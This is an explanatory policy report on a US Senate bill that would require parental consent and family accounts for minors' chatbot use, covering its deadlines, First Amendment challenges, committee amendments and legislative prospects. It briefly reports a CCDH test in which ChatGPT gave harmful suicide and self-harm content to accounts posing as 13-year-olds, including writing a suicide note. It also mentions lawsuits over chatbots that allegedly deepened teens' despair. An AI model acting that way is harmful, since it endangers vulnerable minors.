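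SB 1119 was also clearer than the federal bill about how to count violations. In the June version, public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 per child for an intentional one. For one violation against each of 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million if the violations were negligent and $150 million if they were intentional. Minors who suffered actual harm, or their parents, could also sue.

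Companies would therefore still have to follow different rules in different states. Like COPPA, the laws on student privacy would stay in force.

### When the requirements would begin

The requirements would take effect one year after enactment, all on the same day and for companies of every size. If the April text became law on March 1, 2027, the main dates would be:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
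| **March 1, 2028** | Companies must comply; the National Science Foundation must report its findings |
| **March 1, 2029** | Deadline for the foundation to conduct or commission the study |
| **March 1, 2030** | The Government Accountability Office must report on how the law is working |

A year is probably enough time for OpenAI to comply, since it already links parents' and teens' accounts. A small company that had to build parental consent, a dashboard and a chat log from scratch would have little time. The April text doesn't require the FTC to write detailed rules or publish guidance during that year. Companies would have to decide what "most protective" means, and might learn whether the FTC agreed only when it sued a company.

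### The two studies

The National Science Foundation's study of companionship and sycophancy would cover the effects on minors' mental health and offline social lives, and the role of design features. The foundation could do the study itself or pay others to do it.

The report on the findings is due a year before the study. One of the deadlines may be a mistake. The foundation could meet both by finishing everything in the first year, or it could report early findings on time and continue the study for another year. There is no penalty for missing either deadline.

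The bill asks the foundation to use existing research and expert advice and, where feasible, to collect new data through surveys, observation and experiments. One year is enough for a review of existing research and perhaps one survey, but not for a study that follows children over time. In the survey of Character.AI users, the two rounds of questions alone were about a year apart. The April text also sets aside no money for the study.

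The Government Accountability Office would have more time for its review. It would have to examine the adoption of family accounts, the effectiveness of each control and how many companies comply, and give the FTC and Congress recommendations for improvement. It would also have to consult companies, parents, child-safety advocates, technical experts and several federal agencies.

The office's hardest task would be getting data. The April text doesn't require companies to publish how many parents open family accounts or how often a control fails, so the office would depend largely on what companies chose to share. The bill also doesn't require anyone to measure how minors were using chatbots just before the law took effect. Without that baseline, the office would struggle to show whether family accounts had made any child safer, even if it could count the accounts.

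## Could the bill be struck down under the First Amendment?

Courts could strike down parts of the bill. The most vulnerable are the consent rule for teens and the time limit fixed on ordinary teen accounts. A company would have a year between enactment and the effective date to ask a federal court to block the law, and its argument would need four premises:

1. Minors have free-speech rights.
2. Talking to a chatbot involves protected speech, or the right to receive it.
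3. A parental-consent rule burdens that right.
4. The burden fails the test that courts apply to such laws.

Judges disagree mostly about which test to apply and whether a consent rule passes it. They have said very little about chatbots.

### Do minors have speech rights?

The leading case is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to minors. California argued that it was helping parents, who could still buy the games for their children. The Court held that minors have significant First Amendment protection. It doubted that a state could punish companies for conveying protected speech to children "just in case their parents disapprove".

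Nebraska makes the most sweeping reply. Defending its own social media law, it told a federal appeals court that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech with minors unless their parents consent, according to MediaPost's *Nebraska Battles Tech Industry Over Social Media Restrictions* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas made much the same argument in *Brown*, but in dissent, so Nebraska would probably need the Supreme Court to reverse its position.

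The bill's defenders could argue more modestly that younger children have weaker speech rights than older ones. That argument supports the family-account rule for children under 13 better than the consent rule for a 17-year-old. COPPA has required parental consent for collecting young children's data since 2000, and no court has struck it down.

### Is a conversation with a chatbot speech?

The best-known ruling comes from Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies over her son's death. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the grounds that its chatbot's output was protected speech. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. But she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech.

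The order doesn't help either side much. It came early in a case about an allegedly defective product, not a challenge to a statute, and it doesn't bind other courts. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the order.

A challenger might not need to prove that the output is the company's speech, because a 16-year-old who asks ChatGPT about an election is looking for information, and her messages are speech even if they go only to a chatbot. The company could also argue that it decides what its chatbot will and won't discuss, much as a social network decides which posts to show. The Supreme Court treated that kind of selection as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The government's best reply is that nobody at OpenAI chooses any particular answer. A court would still probably find some protected speech, because otherwise Congress could ban chatbots from discussing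 politics.

### Does asking a parent first burden speech?

Ohio requires social networks to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account. In the state's appeal brief, the Ohio Attorney General (2025) argued that this rule regulates conduct instead of speech, and that states have long limited children's ability to make contracts.

The Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's law 2–1 on June 18, 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, a case brought by an internet trade association. Judge Eric Clay's lead opinion sided with Ohio but found that the law does affect speech, because some teens won't get consent and others won't ask, so the companies' speech will reach fewer people.

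The CHATBOT Act would have the same effect, although a teen could still chat without logging in where a service allows it. Reason Foundation also objects that adults would lose the ability to speak anonymously if companies checked everyone's age. That argument is harder to win because the April text doesn't require age checks, so a court might attribute the burden to the companies' own choices.

### Which test would a court apply?

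Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Laws seldom survive strict scrutiny but often survive intermediate scrutiny.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which the bill's defenders would like to rely on, doesn't settle the question for most chatbot use. In that case the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a lot of sexual material. Minors have no right to see that material, so the Court had to consider only an incidental burden on adults. Most chatbot use involves material that teenagers do have a right to read, such as an explanation of photosynthesis.

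Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, see the Ohio ruling as evidence that the approach in *Paxton* is spreading beyond pornography. They may be right about the general trend, but Clay didn't use *Paxton* to justify a more lenient test. He applied strict scrutiny because the Ohio law's coverage depended partly on subject matter. The law exempted some news sites and listed subject matter among the factors for deciding whether children were likely to use a site.

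The U.S. Senate's April text has no such list of factors, but it does exempt chatbots that are limited to education. A company could argue that this exemption favors lessons over other conversation, because a court would have to look at what a chatbot talks about to apply it. The government could answer that the exemption covers "any knowledge, skill, or craft" and so depends on a product's purpose, not its topic. The exemption was probably meant to spare schools some trouble, but if a court rejected the government's argument, the consent rule would have to survive strict scrutiny, the hardest First Amendment test to pass.

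### Would the consent rule pass?

Clay found that Ohio's rule passed strict scrutiny and gave two main reasons why *Brown* was different. California had restricted a particular kind of content, whereas Ohio didn't limit what minors could see once a parent consented. Ohio also had better evidence of harm, including a US Surgeon General's advisory linking social media to poor mental health. Clay added that parental involvement is useful in itself, because much of the danger comes from unsupervised use.

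That reasoning fits the CHATBOT Act, whose sponsors also want to involve parents. The April text doesn't restrict any topic either, though the committee version adds duties concerning obscene material and suicide.

The evidence is a weaker point for the sponsors. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, argues that Clay was far too easy on Ohio, because *Brown* requires a direct causal link between speech and harm, not just a correlation. Research on minors and chatbots is thinner than research on social media. The April text has no findings about harm and orders a federal study of how companion chatbots affect minors. A challenger would call that study an admission that Congress acted before it had the evidence. The senators could add findings based on the lawsuits and surveys, but these wouldn't show causation either.

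A court would also look for less restrictive ways to protect teens. The industry group CCIA wants Congress to promote voluntary parental tools and digital literacy. Clay rejected a similar proposal in Ohio because parents can't use the tools on a platform they don't know their child has joined. Pew's survey partly supports his reasoning, because many parents apparently don't know that their teen uses chatbots.

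A better alternative would be to notify parents without giving them a veto. The bill already requires both notice and consent, so the government would have to explain why notice alone isn't enough. It could reasonably answer that a parent who knows about an account but can't close it has little control. But that argument rests more on parental authority, a justification *Brown* treated skeptically, than on preventing harm.

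The exemption for assistants inside larger products would be harder to defend. Under the April text, a father could refuse to let his daughter open a ChatGPT account, but she could probably still use Meta AI inside Instagram. The Ohio law had gaps too, but Clay could say that a newspaper's website posed a different kind of risk from a social network. It would be much harder to say that about the same assistant in two apps. If the committee version no longer has the "primary function" limit, the bill is easier to defend on this point.

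### Where the state cases stand

The Ohio ruling is a weaker precedent than the vote suggests, because only Clay found that the law passed strict scrutiny. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio without deciding that question, and Judge Kevin Ritz dissented, finding that the law failed strict scrutiny.

Batchelder objected that NetChoice, the trade association, had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law rather than its application to one company. In a free-speech case, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones.

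NetChoice lost in Georgia for the same reason. On October 15, the Eleventh Circuit rejected its challenge to a law that requires parental consent for users under 16, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). NetChoice hadn't given the court a full list of its members that the law covered. The decision shows that such laws are hard to challenge, but it doesn't establish that they are constitutional.

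The Ohio case isn't over. The Sixth Circuit declined to reconsider it on August 5 (MediaPost, *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law*, 2026), the day the Senate committee approved the CHATBOT Act. Ohio still couldn't enforce its law in mid-August (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now*, 2026). In October, NetChoice previewed its Supreme Court petition in a filing (MediaPost, *NetChoice To SCOTUS*, 2026).

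Tennessee's law is closer to the bill because it covers everyone under 18. In late August, a federal appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block the law, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026).

The Supreme Court has given mixed signals on parental-consent laws. On July 6, it let Texas enforce a law requiring minors to get a parent's permission to download most apps, which would presumably include ChatGPT. Totenberg and Martin (2026) note in *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* that the lawsuits continue in the lower courts, so the order doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in August 2025 that a Mississippi law requiring parental consent for social media was likely unconstitutional, though he agreed to let it take effect for now.

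A chatbot company could avoid the problem that defeated NetChoice in Georgia by challenging only the bill's application to its own product. OpenAI, for example, would have to describe only ChatGPT, not every chatbot in the country. It might still have trouble asserting its users' rights. Conway had let Character Technologies do so, but both judges who sided with Ohio held that NetChoice couldn't assert minors' rights because its members profit from the use that Ohio considers harmful. A teenager could avoid this dispute by suing directly, but a minor generally needs an adult to bring the case, which could be difficult for a 16-year-old whose parents have refused consent.

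### The bill's provisions by legal risk

A court could strike down one provision and leave the others in force if they still worked without it. The table ranks the main provisions of the April text from most to least vulnerable. The ranking is an estimate, since no court has reviewed a law quite like this one.

| Provision | Main question for a court | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Parental consent for teens** | Can Congress require permission for access to lawful speech? | High |
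| **Fixed time limit and ban on unprompted outputs for teens without a family account** | Can Congress restrict the conversation after a parent has consented? | High |
| **Parental access to chat logs** | Does the required access discourage minors from speaking? | Uncertain |
| **Transparency label** | Can Congress make a company display this notice? | Fairly low |
| **Defaults for rewards and payments** | Do these features involve speech at all? | Low |
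| **Ban on targeted advertising** | Does the ban go further than it needs to? | Low |

**Default settings.** The fixed time limit might be even harder to defend than the consent rule. In Ohio, Clay could say that the state was bringing parents into the decision. But the CHATBOT Act would still cap a teen's time on an ordinary account after a parent had consented, so Congress would be overruling the parent it required the company to consult. The government could argue that the cap applies to every topic equally and so deserves only intermediate scrutiny. Even under that standard, it would have to explain why a parent can't adjust the cap on an ordinary account.

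The defaults in a family account are safer from a First Amendment challenge because a parent can change them. But EFF, in opposing the Youth AI Privacy Act, argues that federal courts have largely blocked state "age appropriate design codes" and that Congress can't impose a restrictive default on everyone. That bill limits notifications, so the argument also applies to the CHATBOT Act's notification setting. It is less persuasive for badges and payments, which have little to do with expressing ideas.

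**Chat logs.** The closest case is again in Nebraska, where a judge let the state enforce a requirement that social networks give parents tools to monitor minors' messages. NetChoice appealed in July, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026). A challenger to the bill could argue that teens will ask fewer questions if they know a parent can read everything. The government could reply that parents have always been free to supervise their children and that, for teens, the parent chooses whether to open the family account. But the tool exists only because the government requires it, and a 16-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy than an eight-year-old.

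**Transparency label.** The label is compelled speech because the company must display a message that Congress wrote. A company could object on this ground even if a chatbot's output isn't speech, since the company itself displays the notice. But under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, courts are lenient toward required disclosures of factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service. "This chatbot is AI" easily fits that description.

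The disclosure must still address a real problem without being unduly burdensome. A company could cite the British experiment in which an AI label made practically no difference to adults. The government could answer that young children may not know they are talking to AI. Very frequent labels would be harder to defend, especially in role-play, where each label interrupts a story.

**Advertising.** Courts usually apply a form of intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on commercial speech. A challenger's best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records in marketing drugs to doctors. The bill is easier to defend than the Vermont law because it protects minors' own data, applies to every kind of product, and allows contextual ads and ads that respond to the latest prompt.

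Georgia's law also limits the personal data that companies can use to show ads to users under 16. NetChoice argued that this limit violated Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what others post. Reason reports that the Eleventh Circuit disagreed because the limit concerns the platforms' own conduct. Section 230 would be an even weaker objection to the CHATBOT Act, since Congress can make exceptions to its own laws.

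### CCIA's objections

CCIA said that the CHATBOT Act and two related bills "raise constitutional concerns" in *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026), a statement issued the day before the August vote. In its letter to the committee, CCIA warned that the bills threaten lawful speech but didn't cite the First Amendment or any court case. The letter reads more like a request for changes than a warning of a lawsuit.

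CCIA's main free-speech objection is that the bill's standards are vague. It says companies can't tell when knowledge of a user's age is "fairly implied", especially if enforcers use general information about who uses a service. It wants Congress to delete the phrase and require actual knowledge.

A law can be unconstitutionally vague if it doesn't give companies fair notice of what it requires, and courts are stricter when the law affects speech. But the Sixth Circuit explained that a facial vagueness challenge succeeds only if the law is vague in all its applications. The April text's knowledge standard wouldn't be, because it applies to the individual user and some cases are obvious. A challenge to the time limit would be stronger because the April text gives no number.

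The association also objects to the required defaults, which it says could interfere with useful features and prevent companies from designing better safety tools. It prefers flexible requirements based on outcomes. This criticism is somewhat convincing for the settings fixed on ordinary teen accounts. CCIA's warning about music and news recommendations is less convincing for this bill, because the April text doesn't restrict personalization in general.

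CCIA has several other requests that would weaken the bill whether or not it is constitutional:

- It wants the advertising ban to exclude ads based on first-party data, which a company collects from its own users. A minor's chats are first-party data, so this change would leave very little of the ban.
- It wants the FTC to be the only enforcer and to have to show actual harm to a consumer. Companies would also get a chance to fix violations before the FTC could sue.
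- It opposes letting states add stricter rules, because every state will say that its own law gives minors "greater" protection.

When the senators introduced the bill, committee staff told Axios that AI companies had already seen it and that staff expected to change it. They also said they wanted a law that courts wouldn't strike down on First Amendment grounds. They didn't say which clauses serve that purpose, but several choices in the April text look like attempts to do so. The bill relies on parental consent instead of a ban, doesn't require age checks and avoids rules about particular topics.

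## What did the Senate committee change, and where does the bill stand?

When the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on August 5, 2026, it kept family accounts and the consent rule for teens. It also added duties concerning what chatbots produce for minors. These duties mainly cover obscene material and help with suicide. The full Senate had not voted on the bill by early December. The House has passed its own package, which seems to regulate chatbots more lightly.

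The committee replaced the entire April text with a substitute from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis, and added two amendments from Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The full text of the committee version was not readily available in early December, so the best guide to the changes is the senators' statements, which are short and not entirely consistent.

The Senate Commerce Committee acted by voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted. The committee describes the result as "unanimous support", and Casper reports no recorded objection. The same members split 15–13 along party lines that day over the SCREEN Act, a bill requiring age checks on pornography sites.

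### What stayed and what changed

The table compares the April text with what the committee and its members have said about the new version.

| | April text | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| **Family accounts** | Required under 13; parent's choice for teens | Kept |
| **Parental consent for teens** | Required | Kept |
| **Most protective defaults** | Required | Kept |
| **Time limits, rewards, notifications** | Parent controls them in a family account | Kept |
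| **Parent's access to chats** | Full record | Parents can "oversee" activity; details unclear |
| **Notices that the chatbot is AI** | Parent sets the interval | Regular notices; interval unclear |
| **Obscene material** | No duty | Reasonable efforts to prevent it |
| **Help with suicide** | No duty | Reasonable efforts to prevent it |
| **Response to a suicidal minor** | No duty | Refer to crisis resources; notify a parent in some cases |
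| **Memory, advertising, enforcement, state laws** | Covered | Not described |

The biggest uncertainty among the existing provisions is whether parents could still see full chat logs. Cruz told the committee that family accounts would let parents oversee their child's activity, which could mean the full record, as in the April text, or only a list of topics like Meta's. Modern Action, an advocacy site that tracks bills, says parents could "review chats", but its summary may describe the April text.

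The statements also don't mention whether parents can now adjust the settings on an ordinary teen account, or whether the bill now defines "most protective". At least one important definition was apparently being revised, since CCIA complained two days before the vote that the "primary function" limit was gone.

### Obscene material

"Obscene" has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday speech. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, material is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, which may be why the senators chose the word.

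If the committee version uses the ordinary legal meaning of "obscene", much of what worries parents would remain legal. A chatbot could play a 14-year-old's girlfriend and send him suggestive messages every night without producing anything obscene. The senators could have adopted a broader definition, since the Supreme Court has long let states restrict the sale to minors of some sexual material that adults may buy.

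The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter regulation of online platforms, supports the bill. CCDH (2026) says in its summary that parents could restrict "sexually explicit material", a phrase that covers far more than obscenity. But CCDH is an outside group, and the committee, Cruz and Curtis all use the word "obscene".

### Help with suicide

The committee's press release refers to "materially assisting suicide", while Cruz referred to "facilitating suicidal ideation" (suicidal thoughts). According to Senator John Curtis's office, the bill prohibits companies from materially assisting a minor in "planning or attempting suicide".

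The wording could affect which replies a company must prevent. Suppose a 15-year-old writes every night that his family would be better off without him, and the chatbot agrees. The chatbot could be facilitating suicidal thoughts, but it hasn't helped him plan or attempt suicide. Under the wording that Curtis and the press release use, the company might have no duty to prevent those replies, even though some of the lawsuits are partly about conversations that allegedly made a teenager's despair worse.

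Writing a suicide note would be closer to material assistance. CCDH tested ChatGPT with accounts posing as 13-year-olds and reports that it wrote one for a fictional teenager. Of 1,200 responses to 60 harmful prompts, 53% contained harmful content about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse. OpenAI has since launched a new teen version, so the figure may not apply to ChatGPT today. The test also shows a gap in the new duties, because the statements don't mention eating disorders, drugs or self-harm without suicidal intent.

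The narrower wording, "materially assisting", would be easier to defend in court. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a state ban on encouraging or advising suicide because it restricted too much protected speech, but upheld the ban on assisting suicide. A federal court wouldn't have to follow that decision, and a chatbot's output might not count as speech. Still, a sponsor worried about the First Amendment would have good reason to prefer the narrower wording.

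### "Reasonable efforts" or a prohibition

The statements also differ on how strict the duties are. The committee and Cruz say companies must make "reasonable efforts" to prevent the harmful output, while Curtis's office describes a prohibition.

Suppose a company tests its chatbot carefully, filters its answers and fixes failures quickly, but the chatbot still helps one teenager write a suicide note. The company would probably have complied with a reasonable-efforts rule, but that one answer could violate a strict prohibition. No company can guarantee every output of a language model, so a strict prohibition might lead more companies to bar minors, as Anthropic and Character.AI already do.

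"Reasonable efforts" is probably the actual wording, since it appears in the committee's release, Cruz's remarks and part of CCDH's summary. Curtis's office was listing provisions adopted from the SAFE KIDS Act and may have described them as they appeared in that bill.

The strictness of a reasonable-efforts rule depends on what the enforcer considers reasonable. The FTC could compare a company with its competitors, and OpenAI's age prediction and human reviewers might then become an informal standard that the maker of a small companion app couldn't afford to meet. It is unclear from the statements whether the rule takes a company's size into account.

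### Crisis referrals and notice to parents

Companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources, such as a suicide hotline. Cruz said that if the child or teen "is connected to a family account", companies would also have to notify the parents. Curtis's office describes a broader duty to notify a parent "as soon as feasibly possible" if a minor asks about committing suicide, and doesn't mention family accounts.

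This difference would most affect a 16-year-old with an ordinary account. The chatbot would give her a hotline number without notifying her parents, according to Cruz's description, but Curtis's suggests the company might have to contact the parent who consented to her account. Cruz is probably right about the condition, because he stated it explicitly and Curtis's office was summarizing. If so, a parent who turned down a family account to respect a teen's privacy would not get the warning unless the company sent one voluntarily.

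The two descriptions also suggest different triggers. A student may ask about suicide only because she is reading Romeo and Juliet, while a teenager who gives away her belongings and says goodbye may be suicidal and never ask about it. A company that notified parents of every question about suicide would send many false alarms. OpenAI reduces false alarms by having trained people review possible cases, but this takes time, and it isn't clear how much "as soon as feasibly possible" would allow.

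None of the statements mentions an exception for a minor whose parent caused the crisis, so a notice could alert an abusive parent, as the chat log could. A good rule would let the company contact another adult or a child-protection agency instead.

### Where the new duties came from

Curtis and Schiff had proposed most of the known additions in June in their SAFE KIDS Act. According to Curtis's office, Cruz took four provisions from that bill: regular AI disclosures, the limits on suicide assistance, the limits on obscene material, and a single duty to notify parents and refer minors to crisis resources.

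The April text already let parents schedule such disclosures. The office's description suggests that companies would now have to show them regularly regardless of what parents choose, though the office may just be describing the old control differently.

Cruz seems to have left out some of the SAFE KIDS Act's stronger ideas. That bill provides for independent audits and defines an "age signal" as machine-readable information showing whether a user has turned 18, but neither is on the list from Curtis's office. Audits would have given the FTC evidence of whether a company's efforts were reasonable, and age signals would have served much the same purpose as the child flag that ITIF proposes.

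The origin of Kim's amendments is less clear. On July 28, eight days before the vote, Kim and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026), or CHAT Act 2.0. According to the Office of Senator Kim, that bill would require AI disclosures, limits on use, break reminders and crisis referrals. It would also prohibit AI from providing crisis counseling to minors and apply different safeguards to educational, companion and health chatbots.

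Given the timing, Kim's amendments could plausibly have come from this bill. But the committee's record lists them only as "Kim 1" and "Kim 2", both "as modified", and the crisis referrals could equally have come from the SAFE KIDS Act. If Kim added the counseling ban, it would be the most important of these changes, because a chatbot might then have to give a suicidal teenager a hotline number and refuse to discuss the problem further.

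### Supporters and critics

The committee's August release names 18 groups that support the bill. They are unusually varied:

- **Teachers and counselors:** the American Federation of Teachers and the American Counseling Association.
- **AI and technology policy groups:** Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Digital Progress Institute and Encode AI.
- **Conservative groups:** the America First Policy Institute, American Principles Project, Bull Moose Project, Citizens for Renewing America and the Concerned Women for America Legislative Action Committee.
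- **Groups concerned with trafficking, sexual exploitation or bullying:** 3Strands Global Foundation, David's Legacy Foundation, Enough Is Enough, the Interparliamentary Taskforce on Human Trafficking, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Street Grace.
- **Others:** the HSA Coalition and Pearl at the Mailbox.

AASA, the school superintendents' association, is "generally supportive" but will wait for a full Senate vote before formally endorsing the bill, according to its *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2026).

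The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the committee before the vote that some of the bills under consideration fell short of their goals and raised significant constitutional concerns. It singled out the CHATBOT Act and the Kids Online Safety Act, according to K-12 Dive. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner groups objected that the package left the country without enforceable AI rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages, Liu reports. Their description of the package is fair, but it is a weak reason to oppose a bill about children.

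### Where the bill stands in December 2026

After the August vote, Cruz said he would seek passage in the Senate and continue negotiating with the House. Modern Action's latest entry is the committee's order to report the bill favorably with a substitute, meaning the committee agreed to send it to the full Senate for a vote. On August 28, CCDH also listed the bill as awaiting that vote, and no vote had been reported by early December.

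The bill also needs a sponsor in the House. CCDH lists House leads for some other bills but none for this one. Even if the Senate passes the bill, the House may not act on it. In January, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on sexual deepfakes, and the House still hadn't acted on it by late August.

The bill will expire if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and take it back through committee. They might avoid this by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on November 17 that senators hoped to use the defense bill for online safety measures. It is unclear whether the CHATBOT Act would be one of them.

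### The House package

The House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), on June 29 by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the package got 11 more votes than it needed.

The House's known chatbot provisions rely mostly on warnings and information. An earlier version of its kids' online safety package included the SAFE BOTs Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and advise minors to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting. It would also bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals such as doctors or therapists (Axios, *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*). In June, House negotiators replaced that version with a compromise that may have changed these rules.

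The June 22 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also includes a study of chatbots and minors' mental health, and a measure to educate minors about safe chatbot use. None of these provisions gives parents an account, a veto or access to chat logs. Under the SAFE BOTs Act, a chatbot would advise a 12-year-old to stop after three hours of chatting, whereas a family account would have let a parent set a one-hour limit.

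The two chambers disagree mainly about a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. The version in the House package omits the "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harm from their design. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that supporters consider this duty essential. Marsha Blackburn, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate wouldn't accept it. The CHATBOT Act could therefore fail in a combined package because of a dispute about social media.

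State law is another obstacle. POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval* says the House compromise lets states adopt stricter protections and doesn't override their AI laws, but the White House wants Congress to override some of them. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader AI bill that would do so, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If they added the CHATBOT Act to that bill, parents in California might gain family accounts but lose the right to sue under SB 243, unless the final text exempted child-safety laws.

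### What would decide whether family accounts survive

Family accounts would survive a merger with the House package only if the Senate insisted on them. A compromise limited to what both chambers already support would probably include AI disclosures and some rules about suicide, but not family accounts. The CHATBOT Act met no opposition in committee, which improves the accounts' chances, but the senators may give the duty of care higher priority.

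Two other Senate bills could change what a family account does. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban some features that the CHATBOT Act lets parents control. The Senate's text of Markey's substitute prohibits rewards, badges, most notifications and unprompted outputs for every known minor, as well as typing bubbles that imitate a human correspondent. Later amendments may have changed this list. If Congress passed both the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act with these bans intact, parents' controls for those features would have no effect, because companies couldn't turn the features on. Family accounts would still cover time limits, payments and chat logs.

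The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in the same week that the CHATBOT Act's sponsors introduced their bill, according to PYMNTS (2026). The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, so family accounts would have no use on services like Replika. But its age checks could make family accounts more common on any general-purpose chatbots that minors could still use, because companies would know which users were minors. A package combining the two bills could ban companions for minors and give parents control over their children's use of ChatGPT, but its drafters would have to agree on which chatbots are companions and which are general-purpose.

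Negotiators might also drop the consent rule for teens, since it is the part most likely to fail in court. Family accounts would then remain mandatory only for children under 13. Several of the largest chatbots already bar children that young, so very few families could end up using the accounts.
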